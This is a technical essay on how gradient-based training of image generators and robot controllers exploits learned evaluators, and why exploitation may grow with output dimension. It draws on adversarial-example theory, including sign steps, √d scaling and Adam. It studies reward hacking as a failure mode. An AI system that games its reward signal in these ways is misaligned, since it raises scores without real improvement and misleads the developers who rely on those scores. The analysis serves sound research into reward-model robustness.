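# Output dimension and the exploitation of learned evaluators

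## The claim and the terms it needs

A learned evaluator is a neural network that scores another system's output. Engineers use one when the judgement they care about is slow or expensive to get. For example, people can't rate every picture an image generator makes during training, so developers collect a limited set of human ratings, fit an evaluator to them, and use its scores from then on. The true objective is the judgement the evaluator stands in for, such as people's actual preference between pictures or the actual reward a robot earns.

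Because the evaluator is a neural network, a computer can work out how the score would change if the output changed slightly. Developers can then train a generator or a controller directly on the evaluator, by adjusting its outputs in whatever direction raises the score. But the evaluator only approximates the true objective, and training can drift towards outputs for which the approximation is bad. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats this failure as a form of adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to a classifier's input until the classifier gives a wrong answer. A well-known explanation of such attacks is that when an input contains many numbers, tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the result. If this explanation also applies to evaluators, an evaluator that scores pictures made of hundreds of thousands of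 numbers should be easier to fool than one that scores three motor commands. This claim depends on several assumptions that can each be true or false separately.

### A picture generator and a hopping robot

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a diffusion model, which makes a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the model further on several evaluators, including the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10, and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), whose developers fitted it to people's choices between two pictures made for the same prompt.

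In each training step the model makes a picture from a prompt, in 50 rounds of noise removal, and the evaluator scores it. The computer then finds the derivative of the score with respect to every number in the picture and carries it back through the last round or rounds of noise removal to the model's weights. Finally it adjusts the weights so that the score goes up. The evaluator's own weights stay fixed throughout. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $x_\theta$ for the output and $r$ for the evaluator,

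$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x r(x_\theta).$$

The factor $\nabla_x r$ is the reward gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to the output. The other factor describes how the output changes with the weights. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the method direct reward backpropagation and recommend it for its speed when an accurate, differentiable reward is available. With it, Clark and colleagues raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement learning method that used the scores without their gradient.

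The robot, Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, is much smaller. It is a simulated figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and it moves in two dimensions. Its controller reads 11 numbers (positions, angles and velocities) and outputs three torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. At every time step the simulator gives one point for staying upright, adds the forward speed, and subtracts a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The robot's total points over an episode are its return, which is the true objective here.

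The evaluator for Hopper is a critic, a network that takes the robot's state and a proposed action and predicts the future return. A common way to train the controller, the deterministic policy gradient, multiplies the derivative of the critic's prediction with respect to the action by the derivative of the action with respect to the controller's weights. This is the equation above with the critic in place of $r$. Clark and colleagues make this connection in an appendix, where they train the image generator through a critic. An important difference is that the image evaluators never change, while a critic usually keeps learning from new returns as the controller trains, so new data can correct some of its errors.

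### Gradients, norms and adversarial examples

The reward gradient is a list with one entry for each number in the output. Suppose that for some Hopper action the critic's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Raising the thigh torque by 0.01 then raises the predicted return by about 0.02, and lowering the leg torque by 0.01 raises it by about 0.01. These figures are approximate because a gradient describes only how the predicted return changes very close to a point.

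There are two natural ways to turn this list into a change of the output. A plain gradient step changes each number in proportion to its entry in the gradient. A sign step changes every number by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry. If no torque may move by more than 0.01, the plain gradient step is (0.01, −0.005, 0.0025) and gains about 0.026, while the sign step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and gains 0.035. The sign step gains more because it moves every torque by the full 0.01, including the one with the smallest gradient entry.

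"No torque may move by more than 0.01" is a limit on one measure of size, the largest coordinate change, which mathematicians call the max norm. For a change $\delta$ with $n$ entries it is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The other measure is the Euclidean length, the ordinary straight-line distance between the old output and the new one:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

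The Euclidean length of a change to $n$ numbers can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the largest coordinate change, and it reaches that ratio when every number changes by the same amount, up or down. The two measures are therefore always close for three numbers but can be far apart for many, which makes "a small change" ambiguous when an output has many numbers. Kim and Sim limit the Euclidean length, while Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limit the largest coordinate change. A third term, per-coordinate change, means the typical size of the change to one number. In a sign step it equals the largest coordinate change.

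Goodfellow and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that someone has altered slightly, but in the worst possible way, so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. They use the max norm because of how cameras and files store pictures. A digital image usually keeps 8 bits for each number and discards anything finer, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two pictures that differ everywhere by less than that precision. In practice, classifiers gave different answers. A sign step of 0.007 per number changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, even though a step of that size corresponds to the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding and is invisible to a person.

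An evaluator can also have adversarial examples, which are outputs whose scores have jumped although nothing of value in them has changed. An attacker alters one input within a fixed limit, whereas training through a reward gradient alters the generator's weights and therefore every picture it makes. Unless somebody adds a penalty or stops the run, nothing limits how much the pictures change. The changes can be easy to see, as when Clark and colleagues used their own method to train the generator to make an image classifier label pictures for the prompt "mouse" as cats. The pictures kept roughly the shape of the original animal but took on the texture of a cat.

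### How large outputs are

Output dimension is the number of values in one output, as the evaluator receives it. For a controller, only the values in the action count. Hopper's critic also receives the 11 numbers that describe the robot's state, but the controller does not set those directly when it outputs an action. In Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated two-legged figure with arms, an action consists of 17 torques, each between −0.4 and 0.4, so the output dimension is 17.

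Stable Diffusion's output dimension could be that of the picture or that of the latent, a compressed version of the picture that the model works on and a separate network (the decoder) then expands. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the latent has an eighth of the picture's height and width, and four numbers at each position compared with the picture's three. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels therefore has 48 times as many numbers as its latent.

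| Output | Numbers in one output | Euclidean length if every number changes by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper action | 3 | 0.017 |
| Humanoid action | 17 | 0.041 |
| Stable Diffusion latent (64 × 64 × 4) | 16,384 | 1.28 |
| The picture itself (512 × 512 × 3) | 786,432 | 8.87 |

The largest coordinate change is 0.01 in every row, but the rows are not perfectly comparable because 0.01 is 0.5 percent of the range of a Hopper torque and 1.25 percent of the range of a Humanoid torque. The last row applies to an evaluator that scores finished pictures, as in the work of Clark and colleagues, though the dimension is smaller if the evaluator shrinks the picture before scoring it.

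### Exploitation and honest improvement

A rising score is what training is for, so the rise alone is no evidence that anything has gone wrong. Write $r^*$ for the true objective and put it on the same scale as the evaluator's score. The evaluator's error on an output is then $e = r - r^*$, and any change in the score splits into two parts:

$$\Delta r = \Delta r^* + \Delta e.$$

The first part is honest improvement. The second part, when it is positive, is exploitation, which is a rise in the score that comes from the evaluator's errors, with no matching rise in the true objective. If a generator's average aesthetic score goes from 5 to 7 while people's own ratings go from 5 to 5.5, then 0.5 points of the 2-point rise are honest improvement and the other 1.5 are exploitation.

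Most authors use the phrase "reward hacking" and define it more strictly. *GARDO* (2025) applies the term when a model that maximises the evaluator's score does worse on the true reward than the reference model. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the true objective to get worse. Neither definition covers the generator in the invented example, since people like its pictures slightly better than before. The looser definition suits a question about timing, because exploitation can begin well before the true objective starts to fall.

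Real training runs mix the two parts. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic predictor, the pictures improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring image. Hong and colleagues trained a different image generator, Janus-Pro, by reinforcement learning on the Human Preference Score. Its overall result on a separate benchmark rose from 0.28 to 0.36, but its pictures showed garish colours and malformed objects. Part of the reason is that the evaluator detects such defects poorly. The researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with visible defects, and the Human Preference Score scored the clean picture higher in only 108 of them, barely better than chance.

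Errors of this kind are likely to be worst far from the evaluator's training data. Uehara and colleagues warn that a learned reward can be high in such regions even where the real reward is low, because there are no training examples there to lower it.

Separating the two parts requires measuring the true objective without the evaluator. For Hopper, this is easily done by running the controller in the simulator and adding up the rewards. Measuring it for pictures is hard because people cannot rate everything a generator makes, so Kim and Sim use two other learned evaluators, PickScore and ImageReward. They acknowledge that this works only if the evaluators have different weaknesses.

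Exploitation requires an evaluator that learned its scoring from data and got some of it wrong, so the definition excludes failures in which the score is correct but the goal is incomplete. For example, Clark and colleagues also trained the generator to make pictures that the JPEG format compresses badly, using the compression procedure to compute the score. Too much of this training produced an octopus with more than eight arms. The score was correct because the pictures were hard to compress, but the developers had not included octopus anatomy in the goal.

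### The argument in four premises

Goodfellow and colleagues give the reasoning about size, for classifiers, and Kim and Sim connect adversarial attacks to training on a reward. Together, they suggest the following argument.

1. **The evaluator is roughly linear over the changes that training makes.** The slope of the score at the starting output then predicts the score some distance away. This fails if the slope flattens or reverses before the output has moved far enough to matter.
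2. **For a given per-coordinate change, the available gain in score grows with the number of coordinates.** Each number contributes a little, and a larger output has more contributors. This fails if the evaluator's sensitivity to each single number shrinks as fast as the count of numbers rises.
3. **The trained network can make the needed pattern of changes.** Training adjusts weights, and the output moves only as the weights allow. This fails if the network can move its output in just a few independent directions (its reachable dimension) and the pattern lies outside them.
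4. **The gained score reflects evaluator error and no true improvement.** This fails if the changes that raise the score also make the output better, in which case training has worked as intended.

*Conclusion:* other things equal, training exploits the evaluators of larger outputs sooner.

"Sooner" can mean after fewer training steps or after a smaller change to each number. The argument applies most directly to the second meaning. The number of steps needed to make that change also depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the weights affect the output.

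Only the premise about the available gain mentions output size. The other premises must hold about equally well for small and large outputs, or they could cancel or exaggerate the effect. The premise about evaluator error is the most open to doubt, because small changes can add up to real improvement just as well. If many changes each make a picture slightly better, together they make it much better and raise its score much more. A large output gives training more room to raise the score, but we need a further fact about the evaluator to show that the higher score would come from its errors.

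"Other things equal" also rules out the most obvious comparison, between Stable Diffusion and Hopper. Their output dimensions differ by a factor of about 260,000, but they also differ in the data used to train their evaluators, in whether the evaluator keeps learning, and in how precisely anyone can measure the true objective. If the image generator exploited its evaluator first, any of these differences could be the reason.

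## How small changes across many dimensions add up to a large change in score

The premises about linearity and the available gain both come from a short calculation that Goodfellow and colleagues made for the simplest kind of classifier. The calculation overstates how fast the gain grows with dimension because it leaves out how developers scale a network's weights. With that scaling included, the gain from a fixed change to each coordinate grows as the square root of the dimension. Whether training then exploits an evaluator in fewer steps depends on how the training algorithm sets the size of its steps.

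### The linear explanation

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For an input $x$ with $d$ numbers and a list of weights $w$, the score is $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input changes the score by exactly $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose that no number may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Each term $w_i\delta_i$ is then largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. That is a sign step, since the gradient of a linear score is $w$ itself, and it gains

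$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|) = \varepsilon\, m\, d,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the same for any $d$, but every extra number adds a term to the gain. If $m$ stays the same, an input with a thousand times as many numbers offers a thousand times the gain.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Developers choose such units partly because nearly linear networks are easy to train. To attack a network, the researchers computed the gradient of its training loss with respect to the input. They then took a single step, changing every input value by the same small amount in the direction that the sign of its gradient showed would increase the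 loss. A step based only on the slope at the starting point would often fail if the loss curved sharply.

They tried this on classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Classifier | Images | Step per number | Wrong answers after the step | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
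| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (deep, piecewise linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network (strongly nonlinear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Before the attack, the logistic regression misclassified only 1.6 percent of its digits. A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from blank paper to full ink, so the changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The radial basis function network is confident only about inputs close to its stored points. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but its confidence fell from about 60 percent on ordinary digits to about 1 percent on its mistakes. This supports the linear explanation, because the least linear model was also the only one that did not make confident mistakes.

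The researchers also took one picture of a 4 and varied the size of the step. The maxout network's scores for the ten digits rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. These results are evidence for the premise about linearity but not about dimension, which is fixed within each dataset at 784 numbers per picture for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate dimension either, because the experiments also used different networks and different steps.

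### Why the gain grows like the square root of the dimension

The formula $\varepsilon m d$ grows in proportion to $d$ only if the average weight stays the same as inputs get larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) points out that the average weight normally shrinks. If a neuron added up many inputs with weights of a fixed size, the variance of the sum would grow with the number of inputs, and the signal would explode over several layers. Developers prevent this by drawing the initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the gain is proportional to $\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Going from a Humanoid action (17 numbers) to a full picture (786,432 numbers) multiplies the gain by about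 46,000 under the original formula and by about 215 under the corrected one.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds for deep ReLU networks. In their theorem, the gradient of an output score with respect to the input has a Euclidean length that does not depend on $d$, and each entry of the gradient has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks under these assumptions:

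- The network consists of layers, and each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within one neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input number connects to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes. (Only the result about single entries needs this.)

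The proof works by counting paths through the network. The derivative of the output with respect to one input number is a sum over all the paths from that number to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When we square this sum and average over random weights, the products of two different paths average to zero. Along a single path, a neuron with $k$ inputs contributes a factor of $2/k$ from the variance of its weight and a factor of ½ from the chance that its ReLU is active, or $1/k$ in total. In a fully connected network, the number of paths cancels all of these factors except the first layer's, $1/d$. The average squared entry is therefore $1/d$, whatever the depth and layer widths.

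The theorem's assumptions describe a network before training. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, so we cannot predict how a trained evaluator behaves from the theorem alone. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks separately, using pictures enlarged to several sizes. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, in which a layer's input is added to its output, although the researchers expect the principle to extend to them.

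### A worked example

Suppose a linear evaluator scores outputs made up of $d$ independent numbers, each with variance 1, and its weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The scores of ordinary outputs then have a standard deviation of about 1. The average absolute value of a weight is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, so moving each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about $0.8 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{d}$ standard deviations in total.

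| Output | Numbers ($d$) | Gain from a sign step of 0.01 | Typical change from random signs | Sign step needed to gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper action | 3 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid action | 17 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion latent | 16,384 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| Full picture | 786,432 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |

A gain of 1 standard deviation raises an average output above roughly 84 percent of ordinary ones, while a gain of 7.1 standard deviations puts it far beyond anything in the data. For the Humanoid action, a step of 0.01 has almost no effect on the score.

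The random signs in the table have the same size as the sign step, but a coin toss decides each direction. Most of the contributions then cancel out, and the score moves up or down by about 0.01 at any dimension. High dimension therefore makes a linear evaluator sensitive only to changes chosen to line up with its weights. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best-aimed change to alter a linear classifier's answer. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two answers is flat enough. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gave an earlier linear example with 2,500 inputs, in which the classifier withstood random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial change. Training on random noise also gives little protection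 against adversarial changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random changes of the full size $\pm\varepsilon$, it still got 86.2 percent of the adversarial digits wrong, compared with 89.4 percent without the noise.

The gain in this example matters relative to the ordinary spread of the scores. Dividing every weight by ten would shrink both equally, so it would not make the evaluator harder to exploit. In real pictures, unlike in the example, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and an evaluator can benefit from this by averaging them. Average pooling, a layer that replaces a block of $k$ neighbouring numbers with their mean, gives each number a weight of $1/k$, which is smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt{k}$. The mean of a block of similar pixels varies almost as much as a single pixel does, but adding 0.01 to every pixel moves the mean by only 0.01.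 Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that if a network shrinks its input only by average pooling, its gradient entries scale like $1/d$, and the gain from a sign step stops growing with dimension. The premise about available gain fails in this case. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, average pooling made trained networks harder to fool than other ways of shrinking the picture, but by less than the theory predicted. The gradients of these networks were about ten times larger after training than at the start.

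### The dual-norm rule

The sum of absolute weights appears in the gain because the limit applies to the largest coordinate change. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the best change points straight along the gradient $g$, and the gain is the limit times the Euclidean length of $g$. Both are cases of one rule:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_*.$$

Here $\|g\|_*$ is the dual norm, which measures the size of the gradient and depends on the norm chosen to measure the change. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, written $\|g\|_1$, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For the Hopper gradient (2, −1, 0.5), the sum of absolute values is 3.5, which again gives the sign step's gain of 0.035. The Euclidean length is about 2.3, so limiting the length of the change to 0.01 limits the gain to about 0.023.

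Measuring a change by its Euclidean length can completely hide the effect of dimension. In the worked example, the gradient has a Euclidean length of about 1 at every $d$, so a change of length 0.01 raises the score by at most about 0.01, whether the output has three numbers or 786,432. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear case in which the Euclidean length of the smallest adversarial change likewise stays at 0.1 as the dimension grows. But when a change of the same length is spread over more numbers, each number changes less.

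To compare the two measures fairly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the Euclidean limit grow as $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, the length of a sign step of size $\varepsilon$. A step of that length along the gradient gains about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, slightly more than the sign step's $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The sign step therefore gains more in high dimensions because of its length rather than its direction.

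### What "faster" means

A plain gradient step adds $\eta w$ to the output, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and gains

$$w \cdot (\eta w) = \eta\,\|w\|_2^2.$$

In the worked example, a plain gradient step with step size $\eta$ raises the score by about $\eta$ at every dimension, while a sign step of size $\eta$ raises it by about $0.8\,\eta\sqrt{d}$. With $\eta = 0.01$, a hundred plain steps raise the score by about 1 standard deviation, whether the output is a Humanoid action or a picture. Those steps change each torque in the action by about 0.24 of its standard deviation, but each number in the picture by only about 0.001 of its standard deviation.

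The answer is different if we count queries to the evaluator. Someone with gradient access gets the whole gradient from one query and a backward pass, so the number of queries equals the number of steps. Someone who sees only scores could try changes with random signs and keep those that raise the score. Half of the tries fail and the others gain about $0.8\,\varepsilon$, so the average gain is about $0.4\,\varepsilon$ per query at any dimension.

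| What we count | Gain for 17 numbers | Gain for 786,432 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One plain gradient step, learning rate 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One sign step of 0.01 | 0.03 | 7.1 |
| One query without the gradient, random signs of 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| A change of Euclidean length 0.01, along the gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Larger outputs therefore need fewer steps only if the algorithm keeps the per-coordinate change fixed as the output grows.

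### Adam, clipping and normalised gradients

Most developers train with Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for every number it adjusts, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

It then moves the number by $\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, note that without the averaging ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$) this is a sign step, $\eta$ times the sign of the gradient. With averaging, the size of the step depends on how steady the gradient is. A number whose gradient stays constant moves by the full $\eta$, while one whose gradient flips sign at every step moves by only about a twentieth of that at the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) describes the algorithm as a sign step along the averaged gradient,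 with a size that varies with the ratio of signal to noise.

Adam does not always behave like sign descent. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, trained more than 1,300 language models and found that sign steps along an averaged gradient worked better than ordinary gradient descent but consistently worse than Adam, even after careful tuning. For exploitation, the important case is probably a steady gradient. If a fixed evaluator has a flaw that rewards the same change in every picture, its gradient keeps pointing the same way, and Adam takes nearly full sign steps.

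Adam also ignores the overall scale of the gradient. Multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ equally, so the constant cancels (*Adam*, 2014). A plain step's gain stays constant because the gradient entries shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$, but this shrinking doesn't affect the size of Adam's steps. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) describes steepest descent under the max norm, which multiplies the sign step by $\|g\|_1$. In the worked example, this would make the gain grow in proportion to $d$, faster than with the sign step alone.

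Other common adjustments stay closer to the plain step:

- **Clipping by length** shortens the gradient if its Euclidean length exceeds a threshold. In the worked example that length is about 1 at every dimension, so clipping adds no dependence on $d$.
- **Clipping by value** caps each entry separately. With a very low cap, nearly all entries hit it and the result is close to a sign step. With a fixed cap and growing $d$, the entries shrink below the cap and the step becomes a plain one.
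- **Normalising** divides the gradient by its length. If the step then has a fixed total length, the gain does not depend on $d$. If it has a fixed average size per coordinate, the gain grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

This analysis, including the $\sqrt{d}$ gain per step, applies directly only when an algorithm adjusts the output itself, as in some design problems. When the algorithm trains a generator or a controller, Adam takes its near-sign steps in the network's weights. The sum of absolute values is then over the derivatives with respect to the weights, so a network with more weights can gain more per step even if its output is no larger. Equal changes to all the weights also need not change all the pixels equally.

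### Where linearity ends

A slope predicts the score only until the slope changes, and mathematicians have worked out how far that is for networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) showed that in networks whose layers get narrower, most inputs $x$ have an adversarial example at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and that gradient descent finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that two-layer networks have such examples even when the layers don't narrow, and that one plain gradient step is enough to find them.

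The argument for smooth networks is based on comparing slope with curvature. The inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$, so each number in them has a typical size of 1. The gradient has a roughly constant length as $d$ grows, while the curvature, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change along any direction, is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A move of length $s$ therefore changes the gradient by at most about $s/\sqrt{d}$, which is small as long as $s$ is much less than $\sqrt{d}$. A move of length $\sqrt{d}$, spread evenly, would change every number by about its typical size, so the region where the network is nearly linear is wide and does not shrink per coordinate as the dimension grows. Changing the network's answer takes a move of constant length, which is well inside this region.

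Bubeck and colleagues add that, for ReLU networks of this kind, using the same direction for every input would also work. This matters more for training than for attacks on single pictures, because it is easier for a generator to add the same pattern to every picture than to find a different one for each.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended it to units other than ReLUs. The depth must stay fixed as the dimension $d$ grows. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with $d$ computes an almost constant function, so changing the input barely changes the output. They left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

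The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several defences, some built against one-step attacks and others against attacks that recompute the gradient at every step. All the defences gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and vulnerability closely followed the size of the gradient. This suggests that the size of the gradient explains most of the damage. But the attacks changed each pixel value by only 0.5 percent of the pixel range, and training on a reward often changes pictures far more.

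Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give an exact condition for when the linear calculation holds in ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, so the calculation is exact if the nearest border is farther away than the change needed to flip the answer. Beyond the border, the slope may change slightly or reverse, and the condition does not determine which.

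An evaluator also stops being linear when it saturates. If it squeezes its score into a fixed range, the score flattens near the top, and a gain of 7 standard deviations may be impossible. Plain gradient steps then become tiny, but Adam's don't, because it divides by the recent size of the gradient, so it can keep changing the output for very little gain in score. One could build evaluators that curve enough to resist small changes, but when Goodfellow and colleagues tried networks with quadratic units, every one that resisted the attack fitted its training data badly.

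For controllers, the limits on the action also limit how much the score can rise. If the torques in the critic's training data are spread evenly over the allowed range, each limit is about 1.7 standard deviations from the middle. Moving away from the middle could then raise the score of a linear critic like the evaluator in the worked example by at most about 5.7 standard deviations for Humanoid and about 2.4 for Hopper. The same calculation for a full picture gives more than 1,200, but any real evaluator would stop being linear long before that.

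The caps for controllers are lower, but 5.7 standard deviations is still a very large error if the critic is wrong there. The $\sqrt{d}$ rule compares outputs at equal per-coordinate changes, but a controller can make up for having few coordinates by changing each one a lot, even pushing every torque to its limit.

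## Whether vulnerability grows with dimension in trained networks

The √d rule comes from a theorem about untrained networks, and training could remove the effect. In experiments on image classifiers, ordinary training did not remove it. A smaller change per pixel was usually enough to make classifiers of larger images give a wrong answer, although the size of the effect varied a lot and strong adversarial training could remove it. These experiments all use images, so they don't show whether the rule also holds when the output grows from 3 torques to 17.

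### Pictures enlarged by copying pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increased the dimension of the CIFAR-10 photographs without adding information. They enlarged the pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, so the largest version has 64 times as many numbers as the original. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. For larger pictures, they spread out the filters so that each covered about the same part of the scene. They then attacked test pictures with changes of at most 0.08 percent of the pixel range.

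After training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which determines the gain from a sign step, still grew in proportion to √d. The attacks succeeded more often on larger images, while accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

This growth appeared only on test pictures. On the training pictures, the gradients shrank during training and stopped depending on dimension. The researchers suggest that away from its training data, a network tends to return to the large gradients it had before training. If so, evaluators are at risk, because a generator's pictures are new to them. But part of the difference may come from measuring the gradient of the training loss, which flattens when a network is almost certain of the right answer, as it often is on pictures it has trained on. An evaluator's score doesn't necessarily flatten this way.

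Adversarial training weakened the dependence on dimension. Developers using it attack the training pictures at every step and train the network to classify the altered versions correctly. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the training attacks larger, vulnerability grew less steeply with √d and eventually stopped growing with it. Accuracy barely changed at first, but it began to fall at about the point when the dependence had nearly gone.

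In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels per side to 56 and 112 by copying pixels. With ordinary training, classifiers of the larger digits were much easier to fool, even when changes were measured by Euclidean length. This effect is stronger than the √d rule predicts, since under the rule the length needed to fool a classifier stays constant. With adversarial training, the necessary length doubled each time the image's side doubled, so the necessary change per pixel stayed the same.

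Shafahi and colleagues also proved that enlarging the digits does not change the best possible protection. Suppose every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within a distance $\varepsilon$ for some share of the digits. If each pixel becomes a block of $b \times b$ copies, every classifier of the enlarged digits has adversarial examples within $b\varepsilon$ for the same share, and the reverse holds. The extra vulnerability of ordinary classifiers therefore comes from how they were trained.

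A network can avoid the extra vulnerability by averaging the copies. Suppose four copies of one pixel enter a linear score with weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The copies are equal in every enlarged picture, so only the sum of the weights, 0.2, affects the score. A network that averages the copies, with four weights of 0.05, therefore gives every enlarged picture the same score as one with the uneven weights. But an attacker can change each copy separately, and changing each by $\varepsilon$ can raise the score by $1.4\varepsilon$ with the uneven weights and by only $0.2\varepsilon$ with the equal ones.

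Both sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and ordinary training does not favour the safer one. In a linear model, the four copies always have the same value, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount. Random differences between the starting weights therefore remain after training, unless the developers add a penalty on large weights or train on attacked pictures.

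Leftover random weights are probably not the only cause. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied two-layer ReLU networks at the end of training, when the starting weights no longer matter. In their model, the data vary in only a few directions, but each cluster of examples has a small random offset in the remaining directions. The network learns to use these offsets, and an attacker can exploit that. If the offsets are as large as the theorem allows, the upper bound on the change per coordinate needed to fool the network falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of remaining directions. In simulations, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights helped only slightly.

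Haldar and colleagues then put grey frames around MNIST digits. A frame three pixels wide raises the number of pixels in each picture from 784 to 1,156, and because the frame is the same in every picture, a classifier could safely ignore it. Yet the networks became easier to fool as the frame got wider. The Euclidean length of the change needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, when they limited the largest change to any pixel.

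### The same scenes at several resolutions

Real high-resolution pictures contain extra detail that a classifier can use, unlike copied pixels and grey frames. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of this detail by shrinking about 80,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, from 256 pixels per side to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way as before. But adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so real detail seems to help a network that has learned to use it safely.

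Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, and vulnerability rose with resolution. They also estimated the images' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which nearby images differ. One method gave 12 at every size and another between 29 and 31, while the number of values per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200.

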